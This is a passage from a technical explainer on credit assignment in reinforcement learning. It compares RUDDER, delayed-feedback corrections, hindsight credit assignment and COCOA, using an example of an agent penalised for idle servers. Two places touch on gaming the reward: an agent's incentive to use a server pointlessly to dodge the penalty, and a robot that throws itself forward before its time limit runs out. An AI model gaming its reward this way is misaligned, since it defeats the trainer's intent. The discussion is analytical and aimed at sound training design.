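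Practical evidence for this kind of shaping is also limited. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most reports of faster learning come from grid mazes and other simple systems, while successful work in robotics has mostly used added rewards that lack the guarantee.

### RUDDER

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed a way to learn such figures from finished episodes. The procedure has four steps:

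1. The trainer collects complete episodes and records the final return of each.
2. A neural network with a memory, called an LSTM, learns to predict the final return at every step from what has happened so far.
3. The trainer replaces the original rewards with the changes in this prediction. A step that lowers the predicted return by 0.8 receives −0.8.
4. Any difference between the final prediction and the actual return becomes a correction at the end, so the total for the episode stays the same.

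In the running example, counting the penalty alone, suppose the prediction is 0 before the agent requests the server. The request lowers it to −0.8, because four in five servers stay idle. Later news then moves it to 0 or −1:

| | At the request | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs the server (20%) | −0.8 | +0.8 when the need arises | 0 |
| The task never needs it (80%) | −0.8 | −0.2 when this becomes clear | −1 |

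The later rewards average 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, so the whole expected penalty has already been assigned to the request. If the agent requests the server half the time, an accurate predictor starts at −0.4 rather than 0. The reward is then −0.4 for requesting the server and +0.4 for not requesting it, so the difference is still 0.8.

With the task reward included, the request receives +1.2 at once, followed by +8.8 if the server proves useful or −2.2 if it doesn't. This helps only if the trainer credits the request with the immediate +1.2 and ignores the later rewards. Summing all the rewards from the request onward would give +10 or −1 again, with the same variance as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore propose policy-gradient updates that use only the redistributed reward of the step itself. They prove that this is correct when the redistribution is optimal, meaning that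 the expected later rewards are zero after every decision.

The network still has to learn the figure of 1.2 from noisy returns, but it has the advantage of training on the whole episode, including events after the request. In the earlier example, an unrelated part of the task earned 40 or nothing. If the network's input shows whether that part succeeded, the network can attribute the 40 to it and not to the server. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give a similar example of a watch repairer who wants to know whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. Delivery costs vary with the weather, and a model that recognises bad weather in past deliveries can separate those costs from the ones that depend on the brand.

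Redistribution leaves each episode's total reward unchanged, so the best policy under the redistributed rewards is also the best under the original ones. Training isn't guaranteed to find that policy, and the researchers acknowledge that convergence to it is difficult to prove.

### The delay experiments

*RUDDER* reports experiments on small artificial tasks and Atari games. In one task, the Choice, the agent starts by picking one of two actions, one of which earns a bonus. Random events then add gains and losses that cancel out on average, and the agent receives the total only at the end. The table gives the number of episodes each method needed, averaged over 100 trials. The Monte Carlo method averages full returns. Q-learning is a temporal-difference method, used here in a version that passes credit back several steps at a time.

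| | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 35 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning | 66,141 | 383,422 |

RUDDER needed hardly any more episodes at the longer delay. With a delay 3.5 times as long, the Monte Carlo method needed 4.6 times as many episodes and Q-learning needed 5.8 times as many. This growth is only somewhat faster than proportional, so these figures don't show the exponential growth in RUDDER's advantage that Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest.

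A second task, Trace-Back, resembles an acquisition whose benefit comes late. The best first two moves give a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 to 1,160 episodes, depending on the version, while the best of nine potential-based shaping methods needed about 35,900. *RUDDER* attributes the difference to shaping keeping the original late reward, which still has to propagate back to the early moves. This matters less for the penalty on idle servers, because the potential above cancels the final penalty exactly, but the reward of 10 for a rescued task would still arrive late.

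Adding RUDDER to a standard training method raised the final score, averaged over three runs, in 29 of 52 Atari games. The gains were largest in games with long delays. In Bowling, where points arrive only at the end of a turn, the final score rose from 56 to 192. None of these experiments penalised an agent for acquiring something it never used.

### When the prediction is wrong

If the network estimates a 5% chance of use instead of 20%, the request receives −0.45 instead of +1.2, the same error that a mistaken MONA overseer would make. Later rewards restore the missing 1.65 on average, but counting them to remove the bias also brings back the old variance.

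For the Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues blended the original and redistributed rewards according to the accuracy of the network's final prediction. They ignored the redistributed reward once the error reached a fifth of the largest possible error. This check could fail for idle servers because, by the last step, the log already records whether the agent used the server. A network can therefore predict the final penalty perfectly and still be wrong about how likely the server was to be used at the time of the request.

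A network could learn to ignore the request. If the last situation in an episode includes a count of idle servers, the network can read the penalty from that count. The last step then receives the full −1, as it did originally, and none of the penalty reaches the request. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the changes between consecutive situations, so no single input contains the whole history. They also train it to predict the return at every step, which encourages it to detect important events early. They still blamed explaining away for poor results in the game Double Dunk.

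Random errors in the prediction can also create false penalties. If the prediction drops by 0.05 when the agent opens a harmless file, the agent receives a penalty of 0.05 for opening it. The researchers observed spurious rewards of this kind in the game Hero, where the final score was 15,068 with RUDDER and 32,383 without it.

The predictions also go out of date as the agent changes. If the agent learns to use half its servers, the correct penalty at the request falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the network has to learn the new figure from recent episodes.

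### Later methods

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu et al., 2023) compares several successors to RUDDER. The simplest, IRCR, gives every step an equal share of the return. A penalty of 1 in a 200-step episode becomes −0.005 per step, so the trainer can distinguish the request from other steps only after averaging many episodes with and without it. Another, RRD, fits per-step rewards to the total return, using random samples of steps from each episode.

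Their own method, Diaster, cuts each episode at a random point and trains a network to score the two parts so that the scores add up to the return. A step's reward is how much it changes the score of the episode so far. A second network averages these rewards over different histories that lead to the same situation. The researchers tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks of up to 1,000 steps, with all reward withheld until the end. Over five runs each, Diaster beat RUDDER on all seven tasks and learned faster than IRCR and RRD on most. In the four tasks where the researchers varied the number of cuts, one or five worked best, while no cuts and a cut at every step both did poorly.

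Those returns were sums of rewards for single steps, mostly for moving forward, which suits this kind of method. An idle penalty depends on a use that never happened, but Diaster could probably still learn it. If the episode is cut between the request and the server's possible use, and the second part doesn't show whether the agent already holds a server, the scores can add up correctly only if the request contributes −1 and the use +1. Diaster would then have learned the charge and refund, including the wait for the refund. Other successors divide the return by Shapley values, and a separate family of methods weighs each action by how likely it looks in hindsight.

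*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) first searches for the decisions that could have affected the return, rather than spreading the return over every step. It counts how often each part of the situation changes after each action. If a part changes significantly more often after one action than after the other, the method treats that part as controlled by the agent and bookmarks the steps where it can change. It then averages the full return for each choice at those steps, pooling episodes that differ only in random details.

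The main test is a version of the watch-repair problem. At the first step, the agent sees a watch from one of four brands and decides whether to repair it. Repairing is profitable for two of them. Fifty steps of random transport conditions follow, and the payment arrives at the end. Over 20 runs, bookmarking took an average of 1,532 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. Bookmarking also correctly identified, in every run, which part of the situation the agent controlled.

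The difference between the two methods is statistically significant, but 1,532 is a poor measure of how fast bookmarking can learn. Nineteen of the 20 runs finished between episodes 1,196 and 1,221. The method had to try each choice 60 times for each brand, which takes at least 480 episodes, and Selvakumar measured success over the latest 750 episodes. Those two settings probably account for most of the total.

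Selvakumar also adapted the method to a language model that operates simulated apps. This version bookmarks every tool call that changes something and gives more weight to calls whose output resembles the final output of the episode. The success rate at the end of training was 45.8%, compared with 35.4% for ordinary training, but each figure comes from a single run. The similarity rule looks unsuitable for idle resources, because a server that nobody used may not show up in the final output.

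For acquisitions, the trainer hardly needs a statistical test to find the relevant decisions, since the log already lists every request. But bookmarking would not reduce the variance, because it averages full returns. The standard deviation in the running example would stay at 4.4.

### Uses that come after the deadline

An agent may keep a server from one task to the next, or work on a job with no natural end. The trainer then has to choose when to count an unused item as idle. The agent would have used some of these items later. Statisticians use the term censoring for cases like this, where observation ends before the event occurs.

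Suppose the agent eventually uses half of all the items it acquires, after an exponentially distributed delay that averages 100 steps. A trainer who waits 50 steps sees only 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39% of those uses. The average penalty per item is then (1 − 0.5 × 0.39)λ = 0.80λ, although the correct average is 0.50λ. Training on more episodes does not correct this bias. The bias is largest for resources that are used late, such as a backup that the agent acquires at the start of a project and needs near the end.

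Advertisers have the same difficulty with purchases, which they call conversions. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, notes that a conversion can come up to a month after the ad. In his data from the advertising company Criteo, only 35% of conversions came within an hour, and about 13% came from ads more than two weeks old. His solution combines a model of whether a conversion will ever happen with a model of how long it takes. Together they give the probability that an apparent failure is only late. For an item still idle after w steps, with a probability q of eventual use and an average delay of μ, this probability is

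q e^(−w/μ) / (1 − q + q e^(−w/μ))

In the example, 0.303 / 0.803 = 38% of the items that look idle after 50 steps are used later. The trainer should therefore charge 0.62λ for each item that looks idle at that point. Since 80% of items look idle, the average charge across all items is the correct 0.50λ.

*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) instead corrects the estimated rate by weighting each attempt by the chance that any conversion (here, a use) would have appeared by now. Suppose 1,000 items are watched for 50 steps and about 197 show a use. Dividing by 1,000 gives 20%, which is too low because some uses haven't appeared yet. Weighting each item by 0.393 reduces the denominator to 393 and gives the correct rate of 50%.

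This removes the bias but increases the variance. The table compares three waiting times in the same example. The last column gives the number of items needed for an equally precise estimate of q, as a multiple of the number needed with unlimited waiting.

| Waiting time | Uses seen | Average charge without correction | Items needed with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 39% | 0.80λ | 4.1 times |
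| 100 steps | 63% | 0.68λ | 2.2 times |
| 300 steps | 95% | 0.52λ | 1.1 times |

Vernade and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable. In the long run, learning with a fixed waiting time is as hard as learning in a problem where every success rate is multiplied by the share of conversions that arrive within that time.

Their method assumes that the trainer knows how long conversions take and that the delays are the same for every action. This is less likely to hold for an agent in training, whose behavior keeps changing. If the agent learned to use its servers after 50 steps on average instead of 100, a trainer using the old figures would estimate that it used 80% of them, and would apply a penalty of 0.20λ instead of 0.50λ. The assumption can fail in advertising too. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed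 feedback*, report that delays differ between advertisers, change over time, include some very long waits and often fit no standard distribution.

### Time limits

Whether an item unused at the deadline counts as idle depends on why the episode ended. Pardo and colleagues distinguish time limits that belong to the task from those that the trainer adds for convenience. If the limit belongs to the task, a server still unused at the end is idle, and no correction is necessary. But the agent should know how much time remains, because otherwise it has to apply the same policy early and late. With the delays above, a use worth 10 and λ = 1, a request is worthwhile only if the chance of use before the end exceeds 9%, which requires about 20 remaining steps.

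Pardo and colleagues found that adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved results on many of their simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot called Hopper, rewarded for distance, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out.

If the time limit exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. In the server example, a trainer who stops the episode after 50 idle steps would charge the expected future penalty of 0.62λ instead of the full λ. Chapelle's model gives the same figure. With charge and refund, the trainer has already charged λ at the request, and adds 0.38λ at the cutoff for the refund that may still come. Pardo and colleagues used this method to train Hopper in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

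The trainer needs data to make this estimate. If every training episode starts without a server and ends after 50 steps, the agent never experiences a server that has been idle for 60 steps, so the trainer has no data on how often such a server still proves useful. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting situations for this reason. Here, some episodes could begin with servers the agent has already held for some time.

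The trainer can also wait longer, but then it learns from older behaviour. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes this as a choice between accurate labels and fresh data. One common practice is to wait a long time for conversions. Another is to record each click as a failure at first and add a success to the data if a conversion follows. The second practice could harm an agent, because the early penalties may stop it from requesting servers by the time the corrections arrive.

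Waiting can add variance to the gradient estimate if the policy changes in the meantime. Suppose the agent requested the server half the time when the data was collected and now requests it 10% of the time. To estimate the gradient for the current policy, the trainer must weight each old request by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each old decision not to request by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. These weights become more uneven as the policy changes further, which increases the variance. In the example, waiting 300 steps instead of 50 reduces the number of items needed by almost three quarters, so it is probably the better choice unless the agent's behaviour changes substantially in the extra 250 steps.

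## Does hindsight credit assignment charge the right decision?

Reward redistribution predicts from each decision how much reward or penalty will follow, whereas hindsight credit assignment starts with a later outcome, such as a penalty for an idle server, and estimates how probable each earlier action was given that outcome. If knowing about the penalty raises the estimated probability that the agent requested a server at step 3, the request receives a share of the penalty. Opening a harmless file at step 90 receives none if its estimated probability stays the same.

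Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, introduced the method. Its central quantity is the hindsight distribution, h(a | s, s′), the probability that the agent took action a in situation s, given that it later reached situation s′. The policy π(a | s) is the same probability without any knowledge of the future. Bayes' rule connects the two:

h(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) = P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)

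A ratio of 2 means the action doubles the chance of reaching s′ compared with the agent's usual behaviour, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference.

### The two estimators

The state-based version multiplies each later reward by this ratio:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ × h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s) × rₖ ]

Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in situation s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and sₖ and rₖ are the situation and the reward k steps later. The average covers all episodes that pass through s, whichever action the agent took there. The trainer can therefore use an episode to learn about actions the agent did not take, which is not possible with REINFORCE.

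For a yes-or-no decision such as requesting a server, the formula becomes very simple. If h is the hindsight probability of the request and p the ordinary one, a later reward r changes the logit x by

p(1 − p) × [h/p − (1 − h)/(1 − p)] × r = (h − p) × r

REINFORCE changes x by the same expression, but with h replaced by 1 if the agent requested the server and by 0 if it did not. Suppose p = 0.5 and a reward of 40 arrives that has nothing to do with the server. REINFORCE moves x by +20 if the agent requested the server and −20 if it did not, and these errors cancel only over many episodes. With hindsight credit assignment, if the later situation gives no clue about the request, h equals p, so the reward does not change x.

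The return-based version replaces the later situation with the return G of the whole episode. It estimates the advantage of an action from the episodes in which the agent took it:

A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G)) × G ]

In both versions, a neural network classifier learns h by predicting which action the agent took in a situation from a finished episode. Its inputs are that situation and either a later situation from the same episode or the return that followed. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that learning to predict past actions should be easier than learning to predict the future, because an agent usually has far fewer possible actions than possible situations.

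### The original tests

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried the method on three small artificial problems, averaging 100 runs of each.

In Shortcut, the agent moves along a chain of states and can jump to the goal from any of them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +1. The agent learned to take the shortcut faster with state-based hindsight credit than with an ordinary policy gradient with a learned baseline. The difference was largest when the agent rarely tried the shortcut, because hindsight credit also let it learn about the shortcut from episodes in which it took the long way.

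In Delayed Effect, the agent makes one choice, passes through a series of states that look the same whatever it chose, and ends in a state with either a reward or a penalty. With random rewards with a standard deviation of 2 added along the way, the state-based version performed best. The return-based version did about as well as the ordinary method, because it had to learn how the noise was distributed before it could use returns to assign credit.

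In Ambiguous Bandit, each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other's, and the rewards in the two states overlap. Both hindsight versions learned faster than the ordinary method. When the agent couldn't tell which state it had reached, only the return-based version still learned faster.

Delayed Effect comes closest to the penalty on idle servers because the consequence of an early choice appears only at the end. But its states conveniently hide the choice while the irrelevant rewards arrive and reveal it when the relevant one does. A server the agent holds is more likely to be visible either throughout the episode or not at all.

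### When the agent's holdings are visible

Suppose every situation after the request includes a list of what the agent holds. If the server is on the list, the agent must have requested it, so h = 1; otherwise, h = 0. REINFORCE uses these same values, so every later reward, including the unrelated 40, counts in full towards the request. The trainer therefore needs as many episodes as before.

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. If every sequence of actions leads to its own distinct situation, state-based hindsight credit assignment is identical to REINFORCE. This condition normally holds for a language-model agent that works from a transcript of everything it has done, because the transcript identifies every earlier action. State-based hindsight credit assignment would therefore penalise such an agent for opening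 the harmless file at step 90 as well as for requesting the server.

The method still charges the request correctly on average, but it gains nothing over REINFORCE and requires training a second network.

### When the holdings are hidden

The trainer could instead show the classifier only the agent's current screen, which doesn't list the server. Because the screen looks the same with and without a server, this removes both the unrelated rewards and the penalty. At the final screen of an episode with an idle server, h = p, so the penalty changes x by (p − p) × (−1) = 0.

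The method does credit the request with the reward for a rescued task, because the screen shows the server when the agent uses it, but it omits the penalty for leaving the server idle. It therefore values the request at 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, regardless of λ. At λ = 4 the true value is 2.0 − 3.2 = −1.2, but the agent would still learn to request the server every time.

The penalty can even make the agent more likely to request a server. Suppose the final screen shows whether the agent used a server, but not whether it held one. At p = 0.5, 40% of all episodes end with an idle server and 50% with none, so when the screen shows no use, the probability that the agent requested a server is 0.4/0.9 = 44%. The penalty then changes x by (0.44 − 0.5) × (−1) = +0.06, which slightly raises the probability of the next request.

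The problem here comes from applying Harutyunyan and colleagues' formula where its assumption doesn't hold. The formula assumes that the expected reward depends only on the current situation and action. A penalty for something the agent did long ago breaks that assumption unless the current situation includes a record of what the agent did.

A compromise is to include the holdings in the classifier's input only at the last step, which would recreate the structure of Delayed Effect. Rewards before the last step would then not affect the credit given to the request, and the request would be charged for the penalty. But many agents also receive their reward for completing the task at the last step, and the request would be credited with all of that reward too.

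### Judging by the return

The return-based version does not use situations, so the question of what they reveal does not arise. Its problem is that the proof by Harutyunyan and colleagues assumes every action could have produced every return that can occur. *TreeHCA* (2026), which applies hindsight credit to language-model agents, likewise notes that such formulas need exact probabilities and suitable overlap between the outcomes of different actions.

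The running example has no overlap. Without other rewards, a return of 10 or −1 can only follow a request, and a return of 0 can only follow an episode without one. The return therefore reveals the action, and h = 1 for whatever the agent did. The estimated advantages are:

- for requesting: (1 − p) × G, which averages 1.2(1 − p)
- for not requesting: (1 − (1 − p)) × 0 = 0

The average return of all episodes is 1.2p, so the correct advantages are 1.2 − 1.2p for requesting and −1.2p for not requesting. The first estimate is right and the second is wrong. Multiplying each advantage by the probability of the action and by its ∇ log π gives the average change in x:

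- correct: 1.2p(1 − p)² + 1.2p²(1 − p) = 1.2p(1 − p)
- return-based: 1.2p(1 − p)² + 0 = 1.2p(1 − p) × (1 − p)

The return-based gradient is the correct gradient multiplied by 1 − p, so it is too small. An agent that requests the server 90% of the time receives a change of 0.011 instead of 0.108. The same factor applies if λ is high enough to make requests a mistake, so this agent would unlearn the habit ten times too slowly.

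A smaller gradient in the right direction would be tolerable, but the error gets much worse if the agent also earns something unrelated. Suppose every episode pays an extra 40 for a task that always succeeds. The average return is then 41.2 with a request and exactly 40 without one, and the average change in x becomes

p(1 − p) × [41.2(1 − p) − 40p]

This is positive when p is below 51% and negative when it is above. Training would therefore settle on requesting the server about 51% of the time, although always requesting it is best. The penalty would hardly affect the agent's behavior, since raising λ from 1 to 4, which makes requests harmful, would lower that rate only to 49%.

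Meulemans and colleagues show the same fault with a choice between two actions. The agent takes one, worth 1, with probability 2/3 and the other, worth −2, with probability 1/3. The correct advantages are 1 and −2, but the return-based formula gives 1/3 and −4/3, even with a perfect classifier.

Noise can remove the bias, because the condition holds if the unrelated rewards vary so much that any return could follow either action. But a single return then contains very little information about the request, and the classifier has to detect a difference of 1.2 within a much larger scatter. The return-based version had the same problem in Delayed Effect.

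Harutyunyan and colleagues also derived a return-based formula that does not need the condition. It weights the return by h/π, as the state-based version does with single rewards. In the running example, h is 1 or 0, so the formula reduces to REINFORCE and gives the full 0.108. Meulemans and colleagues tested an estimator of this form and found that it also learned far more slowly than their own method, because a return combines all the rewards of an episode.

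### COCOA

Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis or COCOA, changes what the classifier sees. State-based hindsight credit asks whether the agent would have reached the same situation with a different action. COCOA asks whether it would have received the same reward. It calculates a contribution coefficient for each pair of an action and a rewarding outcome u:

w(s, a, u) = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

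The outcome u can be the size of the reward or a description of what produced it. The coefficient is zero if the outcome is equally likely whatever the agent does in s, positive if action a makes the outcome more likely, and negative if a makes it less likely. COCOA credits an immediate reward to the action just taken, as REINFORCE does, and multiplies every later reward by its coefficient.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that this gives the correct gradient on average if the coefficients are exact and u contains everything that determines the expected reward. Using the size of the reward as u automatically satisfies the second condition.

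They also ranked the possible choices of u by variance:

reward ≤ description of the rewarding object ≤ full situation ≤ REINFORCE

The proof covers the simple case of one decision and one reward at the end. The running example illustrates its logic. REINFORCE uses a 1 or a 0 for the request, and each step to the left replaces these values with an average over more episodes that look alike, which reduces the variance without changing the mean. In larger simulations with randomly assigned rewards, the variances followed the same order.

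### The key-to-door task

Researchers have often tested long-term credit assignment on a task in which an agent can pick up a key, then spends a long time collecting apples, and then reaches a door that only the key opens, with a treasure behind it. The agent has to learn that the treasure depends on the key and not on the apples. Meulemans and colleagues reduced the task to a straight track and varied its length L from 20 to 100 steps. Each apple is worth 2/L or 18/L at random, and the treasure is worth 4/L.

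| Length | Value of an apple | Value of the treasure | Scatter from all apples (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.20 | about 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.02 or 0.18 | 0.04 | about 0.8 |

The last column assumes that the agent collects an apple at nearly every step. The scatter is about nine times the value of the treasure at length 20 and twenty times at length 100. The number of episodes an ordinary method needs grows with the square of that ratio, so it should be about five times higher on the longer track.

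The measurements matched this. Gradient quality fell in inverse proportion to the distance for every method compared except COCOA, including REINFORCE and state-based hindsight credit, and agents trained with those methods collected a smaller share of the treasures on longer tracks. With COCOA, both measures stayed roughly constant from 20 to 100 steps.

At a length of 100, the researchers also calculated the exact probabilities so they could test the formula separately from the quality of the classifier. With these, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a method given the true value of every action. Both of Harutyunyan and colleagues' estimators did barely better than REINFORCE. With learned probabilities, COCOA still needed the fewest episodes, and state-based hindsight credit beat only REINFORCE. The results are averages over 30 runs.

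As explained above for visible holdings, state-based hindsight credit failed because the state recorded whether the agent had the key, so the method credited every apple to the decision about the key. COCOA avoided this error because an apple is worth the same with or without the key.

The task has no penalty for an unused key, but one variant comes closer to having one. Meulemans and colleagues used a track of 40 steps without a door, so that the key always led to the treasure, and after long training they suddenly made the treasure harmful. The agent then had to learn to leave the key alone. A version of COCOA that described the treasure by its features adapted almost at once, because it had already learned that the key led to the treasure. The version that identified outcomes by their reward had to learn about a new, negative reward, but still adapted quickly. Methods based on value estimates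 took longer because many of their estimates were now wrong. An idle server is harder to judge than this key, which was always harmful after the change, because the same server request is sometimes useful.

### What COCOA changes for an idle server

COCOA helps with the penalty by leaving out rewards that the action doesn't affect. Suppose again that an unrelated part of the task earns 40 or nothing, and that the trainer knows the exact probabilities. Success in that part is equally common with and without the server, so its coefficient for the request is zero and the 40 is left out of the estimate. The trainer then needs about 54 episodes that acquire the server to tell that the request is worthwhile, instead of 2,280 with the server and 2,280 without. Opening the harmless file at step 90 doesn't affect whether the server stays idle, so COCOA assigns it none of the penalty.

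Only a request can lead to an idle server, however, so h = 1 for the penalty, which changes x by −(1 − p), as under REINFORCE. The reward of 10 for a rescued task also has h = 1, so it too changes x as it would under REINFORCE. The returns from the server therefore still have a standard deviation of 4.4. COCOA assigns the penalty to the decision that led to it, but does not distinguish a bad decision from an unlucky one.

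Later authors have made this criticism of hindsight methods in general. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that knowing how an episode ended does not separate luck from an action's real contribution. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a small test where the agent's first action selects one of two branches. The agent's last action decides the reward in one branch, and a coin toss decides it in the other. Neither Harutyunyan and colleagues' method nor COCOA assigned fully correct credit in both branches. The test requires correct credit in every episode, which is stricter than being correct on average. An estimator can fail it and still train the right policy, but will usually need more episodes.

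Replaying an episode with the same random events would solve this. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this by altering a recorded episode instead of imagining a new one. Mesnard and colleagues add hindsight information to the baseline.

COCOA also doesn't change the agent's incentives, including the incentive to log in pointlessly. If the agent uses a server it holds 20% of the time, deciding not to use it raises the chance of a penalty from 80% to 100%. The coefficient for not using it is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so the penalty pushes the agent towards using the server. But COCOA treats each reward separately, so a trainer can easily block this effect by setting the idle penalty's coefficient to zero for all decisions about use.

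For the same reason, the trainer should report the penalty for each item separately. Suppose the agent requests each of two tools half the time, independently, and leaves a requested tool idle 80% of the time. If the trainer reports only a total of −1, either tool could have been the idle one, so the probability that the agent requested the first tool is 58%, and the logit for requesting it falls by 0.08. If the trainer labels each penalty with its tool, that logit falls by 0.5 when the first tool was idle and does not change when only the second was. Across all outcomes, the average change is −0.2 with either method, but its variance is about twice as high when the trainer reports only the total.

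Meulemans and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple. COCOA did noticeably worse when it identified outcomes by their reward alone, but still did well when it used learned features of the objects. A trainer penalizing idle resources would not need learned features, because the program that calculates each penalty already identifies the item the penalty is for.

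Finely graded rewards create the opposite problem. If each episode earns a quality score such as 0.8731, almost every score is unique, so a classifier can match it to a particular episode and all the actions in it. COCOA then becomes as noisy as REINFORCE. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating such rewards as if they contained random noise. This groups similar scores together, which lowers variance but adds some bias.

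Meulemans and colleagues also found that COCOA loses much of its benefit if the trainer cuts episodes short and substitutes an estimate of the remaining reward. That estimate depends on the full situation, so its coefficients must too, and the full situation reveals the server. Harutyunyan and colleagues had published a formula for shortened episodes in the state-based version, but Meulemans and colleagues found an error in its proof and derived a corrected formula.

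### Errors in the learned probabilities

The figure of 54 episodes assumes exact probabilities, but the trainer normally has to estimate them. Suppose it estimates h by counting how often the agent requested a server among the episodes in which the unrelated part succeeded, and uses that share as h. Applied to the same episodes, this estimate produces exactly the same total update as REINFORCE, because the share is the average of the 1s and 0s that REINFORCE would have used. COCOA therefore saves data only if the classifier also uses other information, such as earlier episodes, similar situations, or a starting assumption that most actions have no effect on most rewards.

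Small errors matter when the unrelated rewards are large. If the classifier estimates h as 0.52 instead of 0.50 after a success worth 40, each success changes x by an extra 0.8. Half of all episodes succeed, so the average error is 0.4, which is more than the correct signal of 0.3. An error in the other direction would train the agent to stop requesting the server. Meulemans and colleagues tested how sensitive their method, COCOA, is to such errors by distorting the exact probabilities with random errors of 0.1% to 30%. On the key-to-door task, COCOA was about as sensitive as a method that relies on value estimates, and its gradients remained better than those of state-based hindsight credit over a wide range of errors.

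The trainer could avoid most of this for an idle server by setting the probabilities by hand. An idle penalty always means the agent made the request, so h = 1. For rewards that the server cannot influence, h = p. But a mistake about which rewards the server can influence would bias the result, and further training would not correct it.

Credit assignment for penalties is especially likely to go wrong when the classifier lags behind the agent's policy. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) found that the state-based method made hardly any progress on Atari games when neural networks learned both the policy and h. They attributed this to slow training of the classifier, high variance, and a tendency for the policy to collapse when returns were negative.

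The collapse follows from the expression (h − p) × r. Suppose the agent now requests the server 90% of the time, but the classifier learned from older episodes and still gives h = 0.8 in every situation. A penalty of −1 changes x by (0.8 − 0.9) × (−1) = +0.1, when the correct change is −0.1. The penalty makes requests more likely, which moves p further from h, so the next penalty increases x by more. A positive reward would have moved p back towards h. An agent that receives mainly penalties could therefore drift towards always acquiring the resource, only because its classifier is outdated.

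Alipov and colleagues built the current policy into the classifier, so that the network only learns how much the later situation changes the probability of each action. An untrained network then gives h = p, and the penalty has no effect until the network has learned something, which is much safer than a penalty with the wrong sign. They also replaced each reward with the difference between what the agent received and what it could have expected, so that long runs of negative values became rare. The improved method beat a standard policy-gradient method on several Atari games, mainly those where credit assignment was difficult and the classifier was accurate. In COCOA, Meulemans and colleagues similarly gave the classifier the current policy as an input.

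Dividing by h also makes the return-based version fragile. For an agent that requests the server 90% of the time and receives a return of −1, the correct h is 1, which gives an advantage of (1 − 0.9) × (−1) = −0.1. If the classifier estimates 0.05 instead, the ratio is 18 and the advantage becomes +17, enough to outweigh more than a hundred correct updates.

*Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) reports such instability in practice. In one test problem, the agent must collect diamonds and avoid fires on a grid, and it learns its total score only at the end. Adding the return-based ratio to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, gave highly erratic results. Limiting the ratio to values between 0 and 1 made training steadier, but the agent still did not find the best policy.

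Limiting the ratio to at most 1 also means that the factor (1 − ratio) cannot be negative. When penalties make an episode's return negative, an action in that episode can therefore receive blame or nothing, but never credit. For example, an agent that walked through three fires and then collected a diamond could not learn from that episode that collecting the diamond was right.

Velu and colleagues' method, Hindsight-DICE, borrows a technique from research on evaluating one policy with data from another. It trains a network to estimate the ratio directly, up to a correction for how common each return is, and limits the network's output. On the grid it reached the highest possible score quickly and reliably, and it learned faster than the alternatives on the two other tasks they tried. But a stable estimate of the ratio doesn't remove the bias of the return-based formula. In the running example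 the exact ratio after a request is p, so the gradient would still be only 1 − p times its correct size.

Estimating h remains the main practical obstacle for language models, as *GraphHCA* (2026) points out. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids a separate classifier by showing the model the successful outcome and measuring the probability it then assigns to its earlier actions. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) treats the exact ratio as too hard to estimate for single words and uses it only as a theoretical target.

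## May the baseline know whether the resource was used?

So far, the baseline that the trainer subtracts from the return has depended only on information the agent had when it acted. But the trainer updates the agent afterward, so it could instead estimate the expected return given what happened during the episode. If a return was mostly luck, a baseline that accounts for the luck will be high or low for the same reason, and subtracting the baseline removes the effect of the luck.

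Mesnard and colleagues developed this idea as counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) and explain it with a football match. Alice joins a game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her partner Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, REINFORCE makes everything Alice did more likely, including her mistakes. An ordinary baseline does not prevent this. Alice knew nothing about Megan beforehand and could only expect to win half the time, so the baseline is 0 and the advantage is 1. A baseline that takes Megan's skill into account is close to 1, so the advantage is close to 0 and Alice learns almost nothing from the win.

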